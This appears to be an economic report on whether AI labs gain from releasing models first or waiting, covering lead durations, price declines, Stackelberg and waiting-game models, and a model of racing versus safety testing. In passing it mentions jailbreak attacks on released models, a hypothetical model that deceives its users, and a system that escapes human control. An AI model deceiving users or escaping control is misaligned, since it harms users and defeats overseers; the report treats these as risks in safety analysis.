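On these figures, both audiences grew by roughly half in about a year. OpenAI still leads nearly four years after ChatGPT came out, and long after other labs matched the model behind it. This is the best evidence for a lasting first-mover advantage in AI. But Gemini's growth shows that a later entrant can also reach a billion people, at least when its owner can offer it through an existing search engine and phone operating system, as Google could.

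### How long a lead lasts

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each had the highest score on the Intelligence Index for roughly a year. From April 2024 the lead changed more often and was usually smaller, according to Demirer and colleagues, whose data run to December 2025. Asoni and colleagues found that many models had matched or overtaken GPT-4 by autumn 2024, about a year and a half after its release. The race was still close in November 2026, when models from two labs, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, according to its *Our latest work*.

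Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models that anyone can download and run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. It concludes that a lab would find it hard to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score also falls quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that it drops about 13-fold a year. At that rate, by this report's calculation, matching a model becomes about 30 times cheaper over the sixteen months that developers typically serve it. On one PhD-level science test, the cost of scoring 75 percent fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

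Other estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* reports a fall of around 90 percent in the first 16 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites declines from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

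The lab that was first doesn't usually respond by cutting its price. Closed models on OpenRouter mostly kept their launch price, and their successors often came out at a similar price. The lab keeps its income by moving customers to newer models, so its advantage lasts only if it keeps improving them. A pricing model from the Toulouse School of Economics predicts that customers who get a lot of value from AI will keep paying for premium models, while those who get little will take cheap open ones.

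Many customers don't need the best model. In December 2025 the most capable model on OpenRouter scored above 0.7 on the Intelligence Index, but about 90 percent of tokens went through models that scored 0.6 or less. On average, people used the most capable models for programming and some of the least capable for translation. A lab that reaches the frontier first therefore gains an advantage in only part of the market, though programming alone made up nearly half of OpenRouter's usage.

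Releasing a model also lets rivals imitate it. In distillation, developers train a smaller model to reproduce a larger model's outputs. Demirer and colleagues found distilled models in commercial use. Rivals need access to the leader's outputs to distill its model, so an early release may help them catch up. None of these studies measures how much time distillation saves rivals.

### The stronger model inside the lab

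A lab that has the best model but hasn't released it gets no sales or user data from it and creates no switching costs. It can still use the model in its own research. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so a lab with a better model than its rivals may build the next one faster. Choi and colleagues call this an intelligence feedback loop, an idea they take from Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). In principle, the loop could let the leading lab keep extending its lead until it dominated the market.

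So far this hasn't happened, at least among released models. If the loop strongly favoured whichever lab was ahead, the lead should have changed hands less often as AI took over more of the work, but in 2024 and 2025 it changed hands more often. The labs all use their own models, though, so the loop may be speeding them all up by similar amounts. Public rankings also wouldn't show a gap between unreleased models. And AI can't yet replace researchers entirely. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

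A lab may hide its lead by keeping a strong model private, which weakens the case for treating a release as the leader's move. A Stackelberg leader gains from its rival's response, but a lab that uses a strong model privately gains without any response, because its rivals don't know how far behind they are. Its advantage is closer to that of the faster lab in Qi's extension. When the lab releases the model, rivals learn what is possible and can start to copy it.

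A private lead also reduces what a lab loses by delaying release. Qi assumes that labs earn nothing from a model until they release it. A real lab that holds a model back for more testing loses sales, but its researchers can keep using the model. The more a lab values its model as a research tool, the less it loses by testing longer before release. Delay does not fully protect the public, because a dangerous model can do harm even while only the lab's staff are using it.

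No lab can hold its models back indefinitely, because it has to pay for its computers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Labs cover part of these bills with sales revenue, which also helps them attract investors to fund the rest. A lab that gives up too many sales may therefore lose its research lead.

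### Does a weak advantage relieve the pressure on safety?

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued that a company loses most by developing AI carefully when being first is valuable. If the first-mover advantage is weak or absent, speed is worth less, and companies are less likely to race to the bottom on safety. They noted that late entrants have advantages too, such as the ability to build on the leader's research. Their analysis assumed at least a moderate first-mover advantage, which they described as a pessimistic scenario.

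The evidence since then is less pessimistic for labs that sell to developers and companies. A lab that releases a model a month late probably loses about a month of extra sales, plus some customers whose problem it would have been the first to solve. There is no sign in the OpenRouter data that it permanently loses a fixed share of the market, as it would in Qi's model. Releasing first may matter more for consumer chatbots, given how long OpenAI has stayed ahead. But ChatGPT created a new kind of product, and most frontier releases only improve on an existing one.

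Labs still face some pressure to hurry. Askell and colleagues also considered a perpetual race, in which companies compete to stay ahead and there is no finishing line. They expected companies in such a race to keep hurrying, especially when the gap between them is small, as recent gaps have been. If the date when a rival will catch up is fixed, an extra month of testing uses up a third of a three-month lead, but only a twelfth of a year-long lead like GPT-4's. The lab faces the same choice about testing with its next model a few months later.

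Even a small advantage can make labs hurry. A 51 percent share is enough in Qi's model, and the biologists in Hill and Stein's study rushed for a modest reward.

Labs also act on their beliefs about the future, which customer data from 2025 may not change. A lab that expects the intelligence feedback loop to decide the contest will hurry to build its next model, however easily customers switch. It may be willing to spend another month testing a model before releasing it to the public, but it is more likely to skimp on the checks it makes before its own researchers start using the model.

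## When does watching the leader make it better to go second?

In the textbook Stackelberg game, both firms know how much customers will pay before either chooses. A lab that releases a new kind of model doesn't know how many people will buy it, or what will go wrong once millions of them use it. A rival that waits can learn some of this before it acts. Being able to learn more before deciding is valuable. Economists call this the option to wait, and a leader gives it up by committing first.

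### Commitment against flexibility

Spencer and Brander (1992) studied this trade-off in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*. Ruble (2016) explains in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty* that a firm in their model must choose its whole capacity either before or after it learns what demand will be. With linear demand, a firm benefits from leading only if the uncertainty is not too large.

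The output example from the start of this report shows why. The price is 1 + u minus total output, where 1 is average demand minus the cost of production and u is a random change in demand that averages zero. The variance of u, σ², measures how widely demand swings. The leader chooses q₁ before anyone knows u, and the follower chooses q₂ afterwards.

1. The follower sees both q₁ and u, so its best response is (1 + u − q₁)/2.
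2. The leader substitutes this into its own profit and gets q₁(1 + u − q₁)/2. Since u averages zero, it expects q₁(1 − q₁)/2. This is highest at q₁ = 1/2, where the leader expects 1/8, exactly as it would without uncertainty.
3. The follower then makes 1/4 + u/2. The price turns out to equal its output, so its profit is its output squared, which averages 1/16 + σ²/4.
4. If both firms wait until they know u, each makes (1 + u)/3 and expects 1/9 + σ²/9.

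The follower gains from variance because it sells more when the price is high and less when the price is low. The leader sells the same amount whatever the price, so variance doesn't change its average profit.

If its rival is going to wait, a leader would rather wait too once σ² exceeds 1/8, which is a standard deviation of about 35 percent of average demand. The follower earns more than the leader once σ² exceeds 1/4, a standard deviation of about 50 percent. Between these thresholds, the leader earns more than the follower but would earn even more by waiting.

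These formulas hold only if demand never falls by more than half, because below that point the follower stops producing. If demand is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount, this limit keeps σ² at or below 1/4, so the follower can at best match the leader's expected profit. The follower can earn more than the leader when there is a small chance of a very large market. Suppose demand is 0.5 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. The leader's expected profit is still 0.125, but the follower's is 0.1875.

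The analysis so far assumes that one firm can lead unchallenged. If each firm can instead choose whether to set its output early or late, and each knows the other's choice of timing, the expected profits, calculated for this report, are as follows.

| | Rival commits early | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit early | 1/9 | 1/8 |
| Wait | 1/16 + σ²/4 | 1/9 + σ²/9 |

When σ² is below 1/8, each firm commits early whatever the other does, and both get 1/9, less than if both waited. When σ² is above 7/36, or about 0.19, both wait. In between, each firm does best by matching its rival's timing. Neither firm ends up as a Stackelberg leader in any of these cases.

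Dewit and Leahy (1999), in *Fighting over Uncertain Demand*, found the same pattern in a model where firms invest in equipment that lowers their costs. They also found that at intermediate levels of uncertainty, a firm with much lower costs than its rival can become the leader by committing early while the rival waits. A lab with cheaper computing power than its rivals could therefore commit early to a market where the others prefer to wait.

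Maggi (1996), in *Endogenous Leadership in a New Market*, finds that a leader can emerge even when firms are identical. Ruble explains that this result differs because a firm in Maggi's model can build some capacity early and add more later. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.4, so that its variance σ² is 0.16. A leader that had to choose its whole output in advance would expect a profit of 0.125, so it would rather wait and expect 0.129. But if it can commit to an output of 0.3 and expand later, it expects a profit of 0.131, by this report's calculation. It produces 0.3 to its follower's 0.15 if demand is low, and both firms expand to 0.467 if demand is high. Maggi likewise finds that the firms end up unequal if the market is about as profitable as expected or worse, and equal if it is very profitable.

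AI labs can also commit partially, for example by selling a model to a few customers before offering it to everyone. But a small commitment has only a small effect on rivals. In the example, such a commitment raises the leader's expected profit by about 2 percent.

### When the leader's move produces the information

In these models, firms learn about demand whether or not anyone has moved. But labs may learn whether a new AI product is safe in public use only after one of them releases it. If both wait, neither finds out. If one goes first, it takes the risk of releasing the product, and its rival learns from the result without taking that risk.

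*The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) adds learning from the leader to the Stackelberg game. Two firms can each pay an unrecoverable cost I to enter a market that is either good or worthless. Once one firm enters, both learn which kind of market it is. If the market is good, the follower enters too, but the leader earns more (U_L) than the follower (U_F). If the market is worthless, the follower stays out and only the leader loses I.

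Let p be the chance that the market is good. The leader expects p × U_L − I and the follower expects p × (U_F − I). Following is better when

p < I / (U_L − U_F + I).

The textbook profits are U_L = 1/8 and U_F = 1/16, and a firm that enters at the same time as its rival earns 1/9 if the market is good. The results below are this report's calculations, assuming that entry costs 0.05 and no news arrives from outside.

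| Chance that the market is good | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 40% | Neither enters, because the leader would expect a loss |
| 40% to 44% | Leading would pay, but each would rather follow |
| 44% to 51% | Each wants to lead, but would wait for the result if its rival went first |
| Above 51% | Both enter at once, without waiting to learn anything |

In the last case the information is still valuable, but a firm can get it only by going second. A lab that is fairly confident in its model may likewise release without waiting to see how its rival's launch goes.

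The range in which both firms wait is narrow here because the textbook leader earns twice as much as the follower before entry costs. Thijssen and colleagues also give an example in which the leader earns 13.3, the follower earns 13 and entry costs 2, so following is better until the firms are 87 percent sure the market is good. Labs that sell to developers seem to gain little from releasing a few days before a rival, so their situation may be closer to this second example. If a failed release would be expensive, even a small chance of failure could make them prefer to follow.

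Hoppe-Wewetzer (2000), in *Second-mover advantage in the strategic adoption of new technology under uncertainty*, applied the idea to adoption dates. Her model adds only uncertainty about the technology to Fudenberg and Tirole's race, as she describes in a later survey, Hoppe (2002), *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*. The new technology raises profits with probability p and otherwise leaves them unchanged. Everyone knows p, and the first adoption shows whether the technology works.

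If p is above a critical value, the firms race as before, and leader and follower earn the same. If p is below that value, the race becomes a waiting game. The first firm adopts at the date that is best for it, because its rival doesn't want to adopt earlier. The follower then adopts only if the technology works, and earns more than the leader.

If p drops from just above the critical value to just below it, both firms' expected profits jump because they stop wasting money on the race. Two labs that share a serious doubt about a technology might therefore release later and earn more than two labs that are slightly more confident.

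But p in Hoppe's model is the chance that the technology is profitable, not the chance that it is safe. If a dangerous AI system sells well and the harm falls on other people, adoption counts as a success and the labs still race. Doubts about safety slow the leader only as far as it expects to pay for an accident, through lawsuits, lost customers or a forced withdrawal.

Hoppe's survey also cites research by Golder and Tellis on 50 markets, in which almost half of the pioneers failed and late movers were more successful on average. Earlier studies had left out pioneers that didn't survive, which made going first look better than it was. But the late movers may have succeeded for reasons other than watching the pioneers. For instance, Hoppe cites better quality as one reason for a second mover's advantage in the US market for anti-ulcer drugs.

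### When everyone hopes to learn from someone else

If following is better, each firm wants another to go first. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, studied this problem without competition between firms. In their model, a firm's profit depends only on its own choice and on conditions that are the same for everyone. Each firm has some private information and reveals it when it invests.

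The following calculation for two firms uses an example from the Ohio State University lecture notes *Chamley and Gale, "Information Revelation and Strategic Delay"*, with numbers chosen for this report. Conditions are equally likely to be good or bad. A firm finds an investment opportunity 70 percent of the time in good conditions and 30 percent of the time in bad ones. Investing costs 0.6 and returns 1 in good conditions and nothing in bad ones. Money earned one period later is worth 10 percent less.

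A firm with an opportunity is 70 percent sure that conditions are good, so it expects to earn 0.10 by investing at once. If it saw its rival invest, it would become 84 percent sure. If a rival with an opportunity always invested immediately, waiting to see what the rival did would be worth 0.128, so the firm would wait. But the rival faces the same choice, and if both wait, neither learns anything from the other.

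In equilibrium, each firm with an opportunity invests immediately with 78 percent probability. At that probability, watching the rival is just informative enough to offset the delay, so each firm expects to earn 0.10, the same as if it couldn't see its rival.

In an earlier version of the paper, Gale and Chamley (1992) found that when there are already many firms, adding more only increases the number that delay. Hardly any firms invest for a while, and then investment either surges or collapses. According to the Ohio State notes, patient firms almost never invest in bad conditions, but they may also fail to invest in good ones. Labs that behaved like this would be more likely to release too little than too much.

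Real labs compete for customers, so a lab that waits risks losing some to its rivals. But competition doesn't always make firms invest sooner. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) models two firms that can each invest in an uncertain research project. In one type of equilibrium, competition reduces the value of waiting and one firm invests before the other. In another, both invest later than a single firm with no rival would.

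How long a lab can wait also depends on what it earns while waiting. In Stańczak and Struski's *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026), a firm makes money while it waits, for example by selling old stock at the old price. The stock gradually runs out, and a firm that moves too late faces a penalty. A lab with a popular model on sale can likewise let a rival go first, but only until customers start to leave for something better. A new lab with no product has less income to support it while it waits.

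Waiting to learn from a rival is not safety investment. In Chamley and Gale's model, the only way to learn is to watch someone else invest, but a lab can also run its own tests. A lab that free-rides by leaving a rival to find out whether a technology is safe may release a safer product without spending anything on testing. Predicting when labs would choose to do this requires models that include both testing and learning from rivals.

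### What a release tells a rival

Public incidents are the most obvious source of information. If the leader's chatbot gives people dangerous medical advice, a follower can put the same questions to its own model before releasing it. The follower also learns how many customers the leader lost and how much the lawsuits cost. This affects how much the follower is willing to spend to avoid the same mistake.

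Attacks on the leader's safeguards may be even more useful to a follower. Thousands of people start looking for ways around a model's refusals as soon as they can use it, and many publish what they find. Before releasing its own model, the follower can try those attacks on it and train it to resist them, without paying for the testing.

Labs also publish reports on the tests they ran before release. A rival can learn from these which dangers the leader looked for, and sometimes how it measured them. Finally, a follower can see which safeguards satisfy regulators and which releases they object to. This is valuable when the rules are new and nobody is sure how officials will apply them.

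But if three months pass without a reported incident, a follower can't easily tell whether the leader's model is safe or has a problem that is rare, slow to appear or hidden by the customer it affected. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten years of use would probably not show up in time to warn anyone. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether safeguards or luck prevented an accident, so they may not know which safeguards to copy.

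The leader also keeps much of what it knows to itself. Its report may leave out tests that went badly or describe a danger without explaining how to test for it. If the leader dropped an earlier version because it was unsafe, rivals may never find out.

How much the follower can learn by watching the leader depends on risk correlation, the extent to which a danger in one lab's model implies the same danger in another's. The correlation is probably high for an attack that exploits something most chatbots share, such as their willingness to play a role, and lower for a fault in one lab's training data. If the follower's model is more capable, it may also be able to do harmful things that the leader's model couldn't, in which case the leader's record would be falsely reassuring.

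A follower also needs time to learn from the leader's release. Suppose a flaw takes six months of public use to surface on average, with the same chance of surfacing each week until it does. By this report's calculation, a follower that releases one week after the leader has about a 4 percent chance of seeing the flaw before its own release. If it waits three months, the chance is 39 percent. Anthropic's typical gap of a week behind a rival is long enough to see the first published attacks but too short to learn much about harms that take longer to appear.

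### Pioneers and their regulators

A pioneer can lose time and money while regulators decide how to treat something new. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first makers of new types of medical devices spent 34 percent longer, or 7.2 months more, in the approval process than later makers. By Stern's rough estimate, a delay this long costs the maker of a high-risk device at least 7 percent of what it spends developing and launching the device.

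Unclear procedures seem to delay pioneers more than the need to inspect novel devices closely does. Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how new the technology was. *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, from Smith School of Business, reports that Stern also looked at nine devices for which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance on what an application should contain and how the agency would judge the device. Later makers then got approval about 40 percent faster, a saving of 6.1 months. The sample is small, and officials may also have become faster with practice.

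Early entrants have an advantage in drugs, the opposite of the pattern in devices. In FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, Stern points out that drugs are a fairly uniform type of product that governments have regulated for decades. Frontier AI models are more like devices, because they change quickly and the rules for them are recent.

A pioneer's delay doesn't necessarily make it better to go second. In an online discussion at IGERT Video Hall, a showcase for research videos, Stern said that the first device maker still benefits from having the market to itself. Slow approval only shortens that period. The loss could be greater for an AI lab, because a 7.2-month delay is nearly half of the sixteen months that developers typically serve a model.

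The result applies to AI only where a government reviews models before release and can delay them. A lab that can release without permission may face trouble with regulators later, but it doesn't lose its head start while officials work out a procedure. Stern's figures also measure time spent in approval rather than in testing, and a pioneer's seven extra months don't make its product safer if they are spent answering questions about paperwork.

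### Learning from a rival's failed trial

Drug companies regularly learn that a competitor's product has failed. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured how they respond. The data cover 10,639 projects between 1997 and 2014, each testing one drug against one disease. All were in phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works and is safe.

Krieger looked at whether companies were more likely to abandon a drug project in the two quarters after a rival announced that it was ending one. Krieger compared these projects with others at the same stage, of the same age and for the same type of disease that had not recently had such news. The rival's drug could be for the same disease, use the same technology (act on the same target in the body in the same way), or both.

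| What the failed drug had in common with the project | Change in the rate at which companies dropped the project |
|---|---|
| Same technology and same disease | More than doubled |
| Same technology, different disease | Rose 18 percent |
| Same disease, different technology | No clear change |

When a company's drug failed, rivals using the same technology had reason to doubt their own drugs. That warning outweighed the extra sales they could expect from having less competition if their drugs worked. In 2018, for example, after a cancer drug made by Incyte failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a trial of a similar drug and cited the failure, and Bristol-Myers closed three trials.

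Related drugs might also fail at about the same time because they share a flaw, even if no company pays attention to its rivals. Krieger checked for this and found no unusual rise in abandoned projects during the three quarters before the announcement, which suggests that companies were reacting to it.

Companies dropped an average of only 1.2 percent of projects per quarter, so even if that rate doubled after a close rival's failure, about 95 percent of projects would still be running half a year later, by this report's calculation. Companies reacted less when their drug was in the final stage of trials, when they already had more results of their own. Krieger estimates that learning from rivals avoided 1,683 quarters of phase II trials, or 3.7 percent of the total, and moved more than $2 billion to other uses.

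The closest parallel in AI is between labs that use similar training methods. If one lab's method produces a model that deceives its users, other labs that use the method have reason to suspect their own models. They would probably pay less attention to a failure in a very different system, even if it served the same customers. Krieger's results also suggest that a lab is least likely to act on such a warning when its model is almost ready for release.

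But the drug companies in this study ran their own tests without waiting for others to go first, and used news about rivals when it came. Krieger argues that they have very little incentive to wait, because trials take years and patents run out in the meantime. The study is therefore good evidence that firms learn from each other's failures, but weak evidence that they hold back in order to do so. It also measures whether companies gave up, which is a cruder response than an AI lab's usual options of fixing the model or adding a safeguard.

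A failed trial is also easier to interpret than most AI incidents, because it tests a stated claim about one drug. Drug companies usually announce when they end a project, so their rivals learn about the problem before the drug goes on sale. AI labs could similarly announce when a model fails its pre-release tests, so that other labs could learn from the failure without anyone releasing a dangerous model.

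## When do labs race to release, and when does each wait for the other?

Choi and colleagues combine testing and learning from a rival in one model. Two labs each have a new AI system, which is unsafe with probability λ. In the first of two periods, each lab either releases its system or holds it back and tests it. In the second, a lab that held back can release.

A lab with a safe model earns 1 per period when it has the market to itself. Two labs that release at the same time split the market equally. If only one lab releases in the first period and its model is safe, it keeps a share k > 1/2 of the market when the other releases. Second-period profits have weight δ relative to first-period profits.

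An unsafe model causes a catastrophe in the period when it comes out, and its lab loses L, or half of L if it has half the market. By the end of the first period, everyone knows whether a released model is safe, and the lab withdraws an unsafe one before it does more harm. Tests reveal less than a release does, because they catch an unsafe model only with probability β, though they never flag a safe one. Each lab keeps its test results private.

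Risk correlation, ρ, runs from 0 to 1. If one lab's model is unsafe, the other's is unsafe with probability λ + ρ(1 − λ). When λ is 20 percent, this probability is 20 percent at ρ = 0, 60 percent at ρ = 0.5 and 100 percent at ρ = 1.

A lab that releases alone in the first period earns 1 − λ − λL in that period. If this amount is positive, both labs release immediately, as they would if they cooperated. If it is negative, the choice is harder because an early release loses money at first and can pay off only later.

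### Reasons to hurry and reasons to wait

A lab may release early to preempt a rival that is still testing and take the larger share k. It may also release early because it expects its rival to, and would be left with 1 − k if it waited. Choi and colleagues call this second motive fear of missing out.

Releasing early can be worthwhile for a lab only if its rival does the same. Suppose tests are perfect, λ = 0.19, L = 5, k = 0.7 and δ = 1. By this report's calculation, a lab that releases alone expects to lose 0.14 in the first period. If both release, they share the market and the liability, so each expects to lose 0.07. If the labs' dangers are independent, releasing early is worth 0.131 to a lab in the second period, which is more than the loss from releasing alongside a rival but less than the loss from releasing alone. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both labs release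 and one in which both test. Both earn more if they test, but neither will test if it expects the other to release.

This race gets worse when the dangers of the two labs' models are correlated. A larger market share benefits a lab only if it has a rival to share the market with, which requires the rival's model to be safe too. When one lab's model is safe, the other's is also safe 81 percent of the time if the dangers are independent, and always if they are perfectly correlated. In the example, perfect correlation raises the gain from releasing early to 0.162, which exceeds the loss of 0.14, so each lab releases whatever the other does.

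But correlation also makes a rival's release more informative, which is a reason to wait. Suppose λ = 0.2, ρ = 0.5 and L = 5. One lab has released a model that proved unsafe, and the other has tested its own and found nothing. If tests catch 90 percent of unsafe models, the second lab's model is still unsafe with probability 13 percent. Releasing is worthwhile below about 17 percent, so the lab releases. If tests catch only 70 percent, the probability is 31 percent and the lab doesn't release. A lab therefore gains nothing by waiting for its rival's result if its tests are good enough that it would release even after the rival's failure. With weaker tests, it can learn from that result and may free-ride by waiting.

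Choi and colleagues also find that a lab can have a reason to wait even if it learns nothing by waiting. If models are likely to be unsafe, a rival that releases first will probably have to withdraw, leaving the market to the lab that waited.

### What goes wrong as the risk rises

Choi and colleagues judge the effect of competition by comparing what the labs do with what would maximise their combined profit. When the risk λ is fairly low, the first-period loss is small compared with the gain from being first, so the labs race to the bottom and both release too soon. At higher risk, there is too little early release. The labs would jointly benefit from finding out whether the technology is safe, but each wants the other to take the loss. When the risk is very high, neither wants to release early, and cooperation wouldn't change that.

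The boundaries depend on the first-mover advantage. Choi and colleagues set L and δ to 1, and their formulas then give the following results for k = 0.7.

| Chance that a model is unsafe | Possible distortion |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | None, because both release at once and would do so if they cooperated |
| 50% to 58% | Race to the bottom |
| 58% to 73% | Too little early release |
| Above 73% | None, because both hold back and would do so if they cooperated |

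The percentages are high because L = 1 means a catastrophe costs a lab at most one period's profit. Each distortion occurs only for some combinations of test precision and correlation. When there are two equilibria, Choi and colleagues assume in this part of their analysis that the labs reach the better one. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can also cause a race in the third row of the table, and can do so even when the dangers are independent.

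### Three cases

Each figure below is one lab's expected profit, calculated for this report from the paper's formulas. The calculations assume perfect correlation, L = 5, k = 0.7 and δ = 1.

| Tests catch | Risk (λ) | Both release | Releases alone | Waits while rival releases | Both test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 23% | 0.195 | 0.159 | 0.231 | 0.092 |
| 90% | 21.5% | 0.248 | 0.260 | 0.236 | 0.290 |
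| 90% | 20.5% | 0.283 | 0.327 | 0.239 | 0.300 |

With the weaker tests and a risk of 23 percent, a lab does best to release if its rival waits and to wait if its rival releases. In equilibrium one lab releases and earns 0.159 while the other waits and earns 0.231, so each would rather be the one that waits.

With the better tests and a risk of 21.5 percent, each lab does best by copying the other. It is an equilibrium for both labs to release and also for both to test, but payoffs are higher when both test.

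At a risk of 20.5 percent, each lab earns more by releasing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release and earn 0.283 each, although each would earn 0.300 if both tested. Testing by both would raise profits only slightly, but it would cut the chance that an unsafe model reaches customers from 20.5 percent to 3.9 percent.

### If one lab commits first

In Choi and colleagues' model, the labs choose at the same time. Suppose instead that one lab, the leader, commits to releasing or waiting in the first period, and the follower sees this before it chooses. As before, the leader is the lab that chooses first, even if it releases second. The profits in the table then lead to three results.

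With the weaker tests, the leader commits to waiting. The follower then does better by releasing than by also waiting, so it becomes the test case. The leader earns 0.231 and the follower 0.159. If the labs chose at the same time and couldn't agree on who would go first, each would release with about 65 percent probability and expect to earn 0.182. Compared with that outcome, the leader gains from committing and the follower loses, as in Stackelberg's output game, but here the leader gains by waiting.

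This kind of leadership does not increase safety investment. The follower releases without further tests, and the leader has no reason to run its own because, with perfect correlation, it will learn everything from the follower's release.

With the better tests and a risk of 21.5 percent, the leader again commits to waiting, but now the follower tests too. Each earns 0.290, compared with 0.248 if both released for fear that the other would. The chance that an unsafe model reaches the public falls from 21.5 percent to 4.1 percent. Once its rival is testing, the leader has no reason to break its promise, because releasing alone would earn it only 0.260. In Qi's model, by contrast, a lab that promised to wait would want to release just before its rival.

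At a risk of 20.5 percent, if the leader promised to wait, the follower would release and earn 0.327, leaving the leader with 0.239. The leader therefore releases at once, the follower does too, and both earn 0.283, as they would without a leader.

The same promise thus succeeds when the risk is 21.5 percent and fails when it is 20.5 percent, and no lab knows the risk that precisely. A leader that believes the risk is 21.5 percent may have a rival that believes it is lower. If the rival releases anyway, the leader earns 0.236 instead of 0.248, a much smaller loss than the gain from a successful promise. If both labs would otherwise release, the promise is worth making when there is at least a 22 percent chance that the rival will respond by testing.

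Early releases are strategic substitutes with the weaker tests and complements with the better ones. When the dangers are perfectly correlated, one early release yields the same combined profit as two, so releases are complements exactly when the labs would earn more if both tested than if both released. In those cases alone, a visible commitment to test gives a rival more reason to test, though it may not be enough to change the rival's decision.

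### What better tests change

Better tests can change the problem that competition causes from free-riding to racing. Under the same assumptions, the next table shows what the labs do at different levels of risk when they choose at the same time.

| Risk (λ) | Tests catch 70% | Tests catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 19.8% | Both release | Both release |
| 19.8% to 21.0% | Both release | Both release, but would earn more by testing |
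| 21.0% to 21.9% | Both release | Both release or both test, and testing pays more |
| 21.9% to 24.4% | One releases, one waits | Both test |
| 24.4% to 28.2% | Both wait, but would jointly earn more if one released | Both test |

In this model, better tests never make a lab release sooner, but they can create a race to the bottom. At a risk of 20.5 percent, both labs release whether tests catch 70 or 90 percent of unsafe models. When tests catch 70 percent, releasing is in the labs' interest, because testing would earn them only 0.136 each. When tests catch 90 percent, both labs still release, even though testing would earn them 0.300 each and leave both better off.

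At this level of risk, tests would have to catch about 93 percent of unsafe models for it to be an equilibrium for both labs to test. Both labs releasing would also remain an equilibrium, even with perfect tests. A lab that expects its rival to release doesn't care how good its own tests are, because the rival's release will soon reveal whether the technology is safe.

The smaller the first-mover advantage, the better tests must be before a race can occur. With perfect correlation and equally weighted periods, the threshold for β is the square root of 1/(2k). If the first lab to release keeps 70 percent of the market, a race requires tests that catch more than 85 percent of unsafe models. If it keeps only 51 percent, tests must catch more than 99 percent. Qi's labs, which can't learn from each other, rush even when the advantage is that small. The OpenRouter data suggest that labs selling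 to developers gain little from releasing first. In this model, where labs can learn from each other, free-riding would then be their more likely problem.

Keeping test results secret also makes an unsafe release more likely. A single lab whose tests catch 70 percent of unsafe models misses 30 percent. When two labs test separately, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one misses the danger and releases. If they shared results and neither released after a bad one, they would miss the danger only 9 percent of the time. By this report's calculation, each lab in the case with a 23 percent risk would then earn 0.333 by testing, and neither would want to release early. At 20.5 percent risk, where tests catch 90 percent of unsafe models, sharing results would make both labs testing an equilibrium, although both releasing would remain one too. This benefit depends on the two labs' tests missing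 different things.

### Who pays for a catastrophe

The race in these examples depends on how the labs divide liability. A lab with half the market pays half of L, so it's cheaper to release a dangerous model alongside a rival than alone. Dividing liability this way is reasonable if the harm grows with the number of customers, as it does when a chatbot gives bad medical advice. It is less reasonable for a catastrophe that one copy of a model could cause, for example by helping someone make a weapon.

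Suppose each lab that releases an unsafe model bears the full loss of 5, whatever its market share. At a 21.5 percent risk, both labs test. At 20.5 percent, one releases and the other waits. If one lab can commit first, it commits to releasing and earns 0.327, while its rival waits and earns 0.239, which is the classic Stackelberg result. The race to the bottom still occurs, but with safer models. If tests catch 90 percent of unsafe models, it occurs when the risk is between 10 and about 12 percent.

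Under Choi and colleagues' own rule for dividing liability, the labs' behaviour depends on λ and L only through the ratio of expected liability, λL, to a single lab's expected one-period profit, 1 − λ. With k = 0.7 and tests that catch 90 percent, a race to the bottom is possible when this ratio is between 1.23 and 1.40. Above that range both labs test, and below it expected liability is so low that they would release early even if they were one company. The low-liability case may describe the frontier labs better than a race to the bottom does, since they keep releasing models within days of each other.

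The outcome the labs jointly prefer can also be bad for everyone else. Choi and colleagues show that if the two periods matter about equally and a catastrophe would do enough harm to society, the public is best off when neither lab releases in the first period. The public may then benefit from what Choi and colleagues call too little early release. In the case with a 23 percent risk, suppose customers gain as much from a safe model as the labs do. By this report's calculation, the public is better off with both labs testing if a catastrophe's harm to society would exceed about 14, which is less than three times the labs' liability of 5. Choi and colleagues also derive a level of liability that would align the labs' joint interests with the public's.

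### Choosing how much to test

This model fixes the precision of tests and assumes that testing requires only time. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out investment in safety. Their results show when labs release, but only indirectly how much labs would spend on tests.

But the formulas do show that better tests raise a lab's profit only if both labs hold back. A lab that releases at once never uses its tests, and with perfect correlation, a lab that waits for its rival's release doesn't need them. In the case with a 21.5 percent risk, if both labs test, a lab that raises the precision of its tests from 90 to 91 percent earns about 0.010 more. Racing and free-riding therefore both discourage safety investment, even though racing brings releases forward and free-riding delays them.

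Real labs test models before release even when they are in a hurry, so λ is best read as the risk that remains after a lab's routine checks, and the first period as extra time to test more thoroughly. Competition would then affect how much testing a lab does beyond those routine checks.

### When nobody can withdraw the model

Choi and colleagues assume that a lab can withdraw an unsafe model after one period. This is plausible for a chatbot that runs on the lab's own computers, but not for published weights, which other people have already copied, or for a system that has escaped human control.

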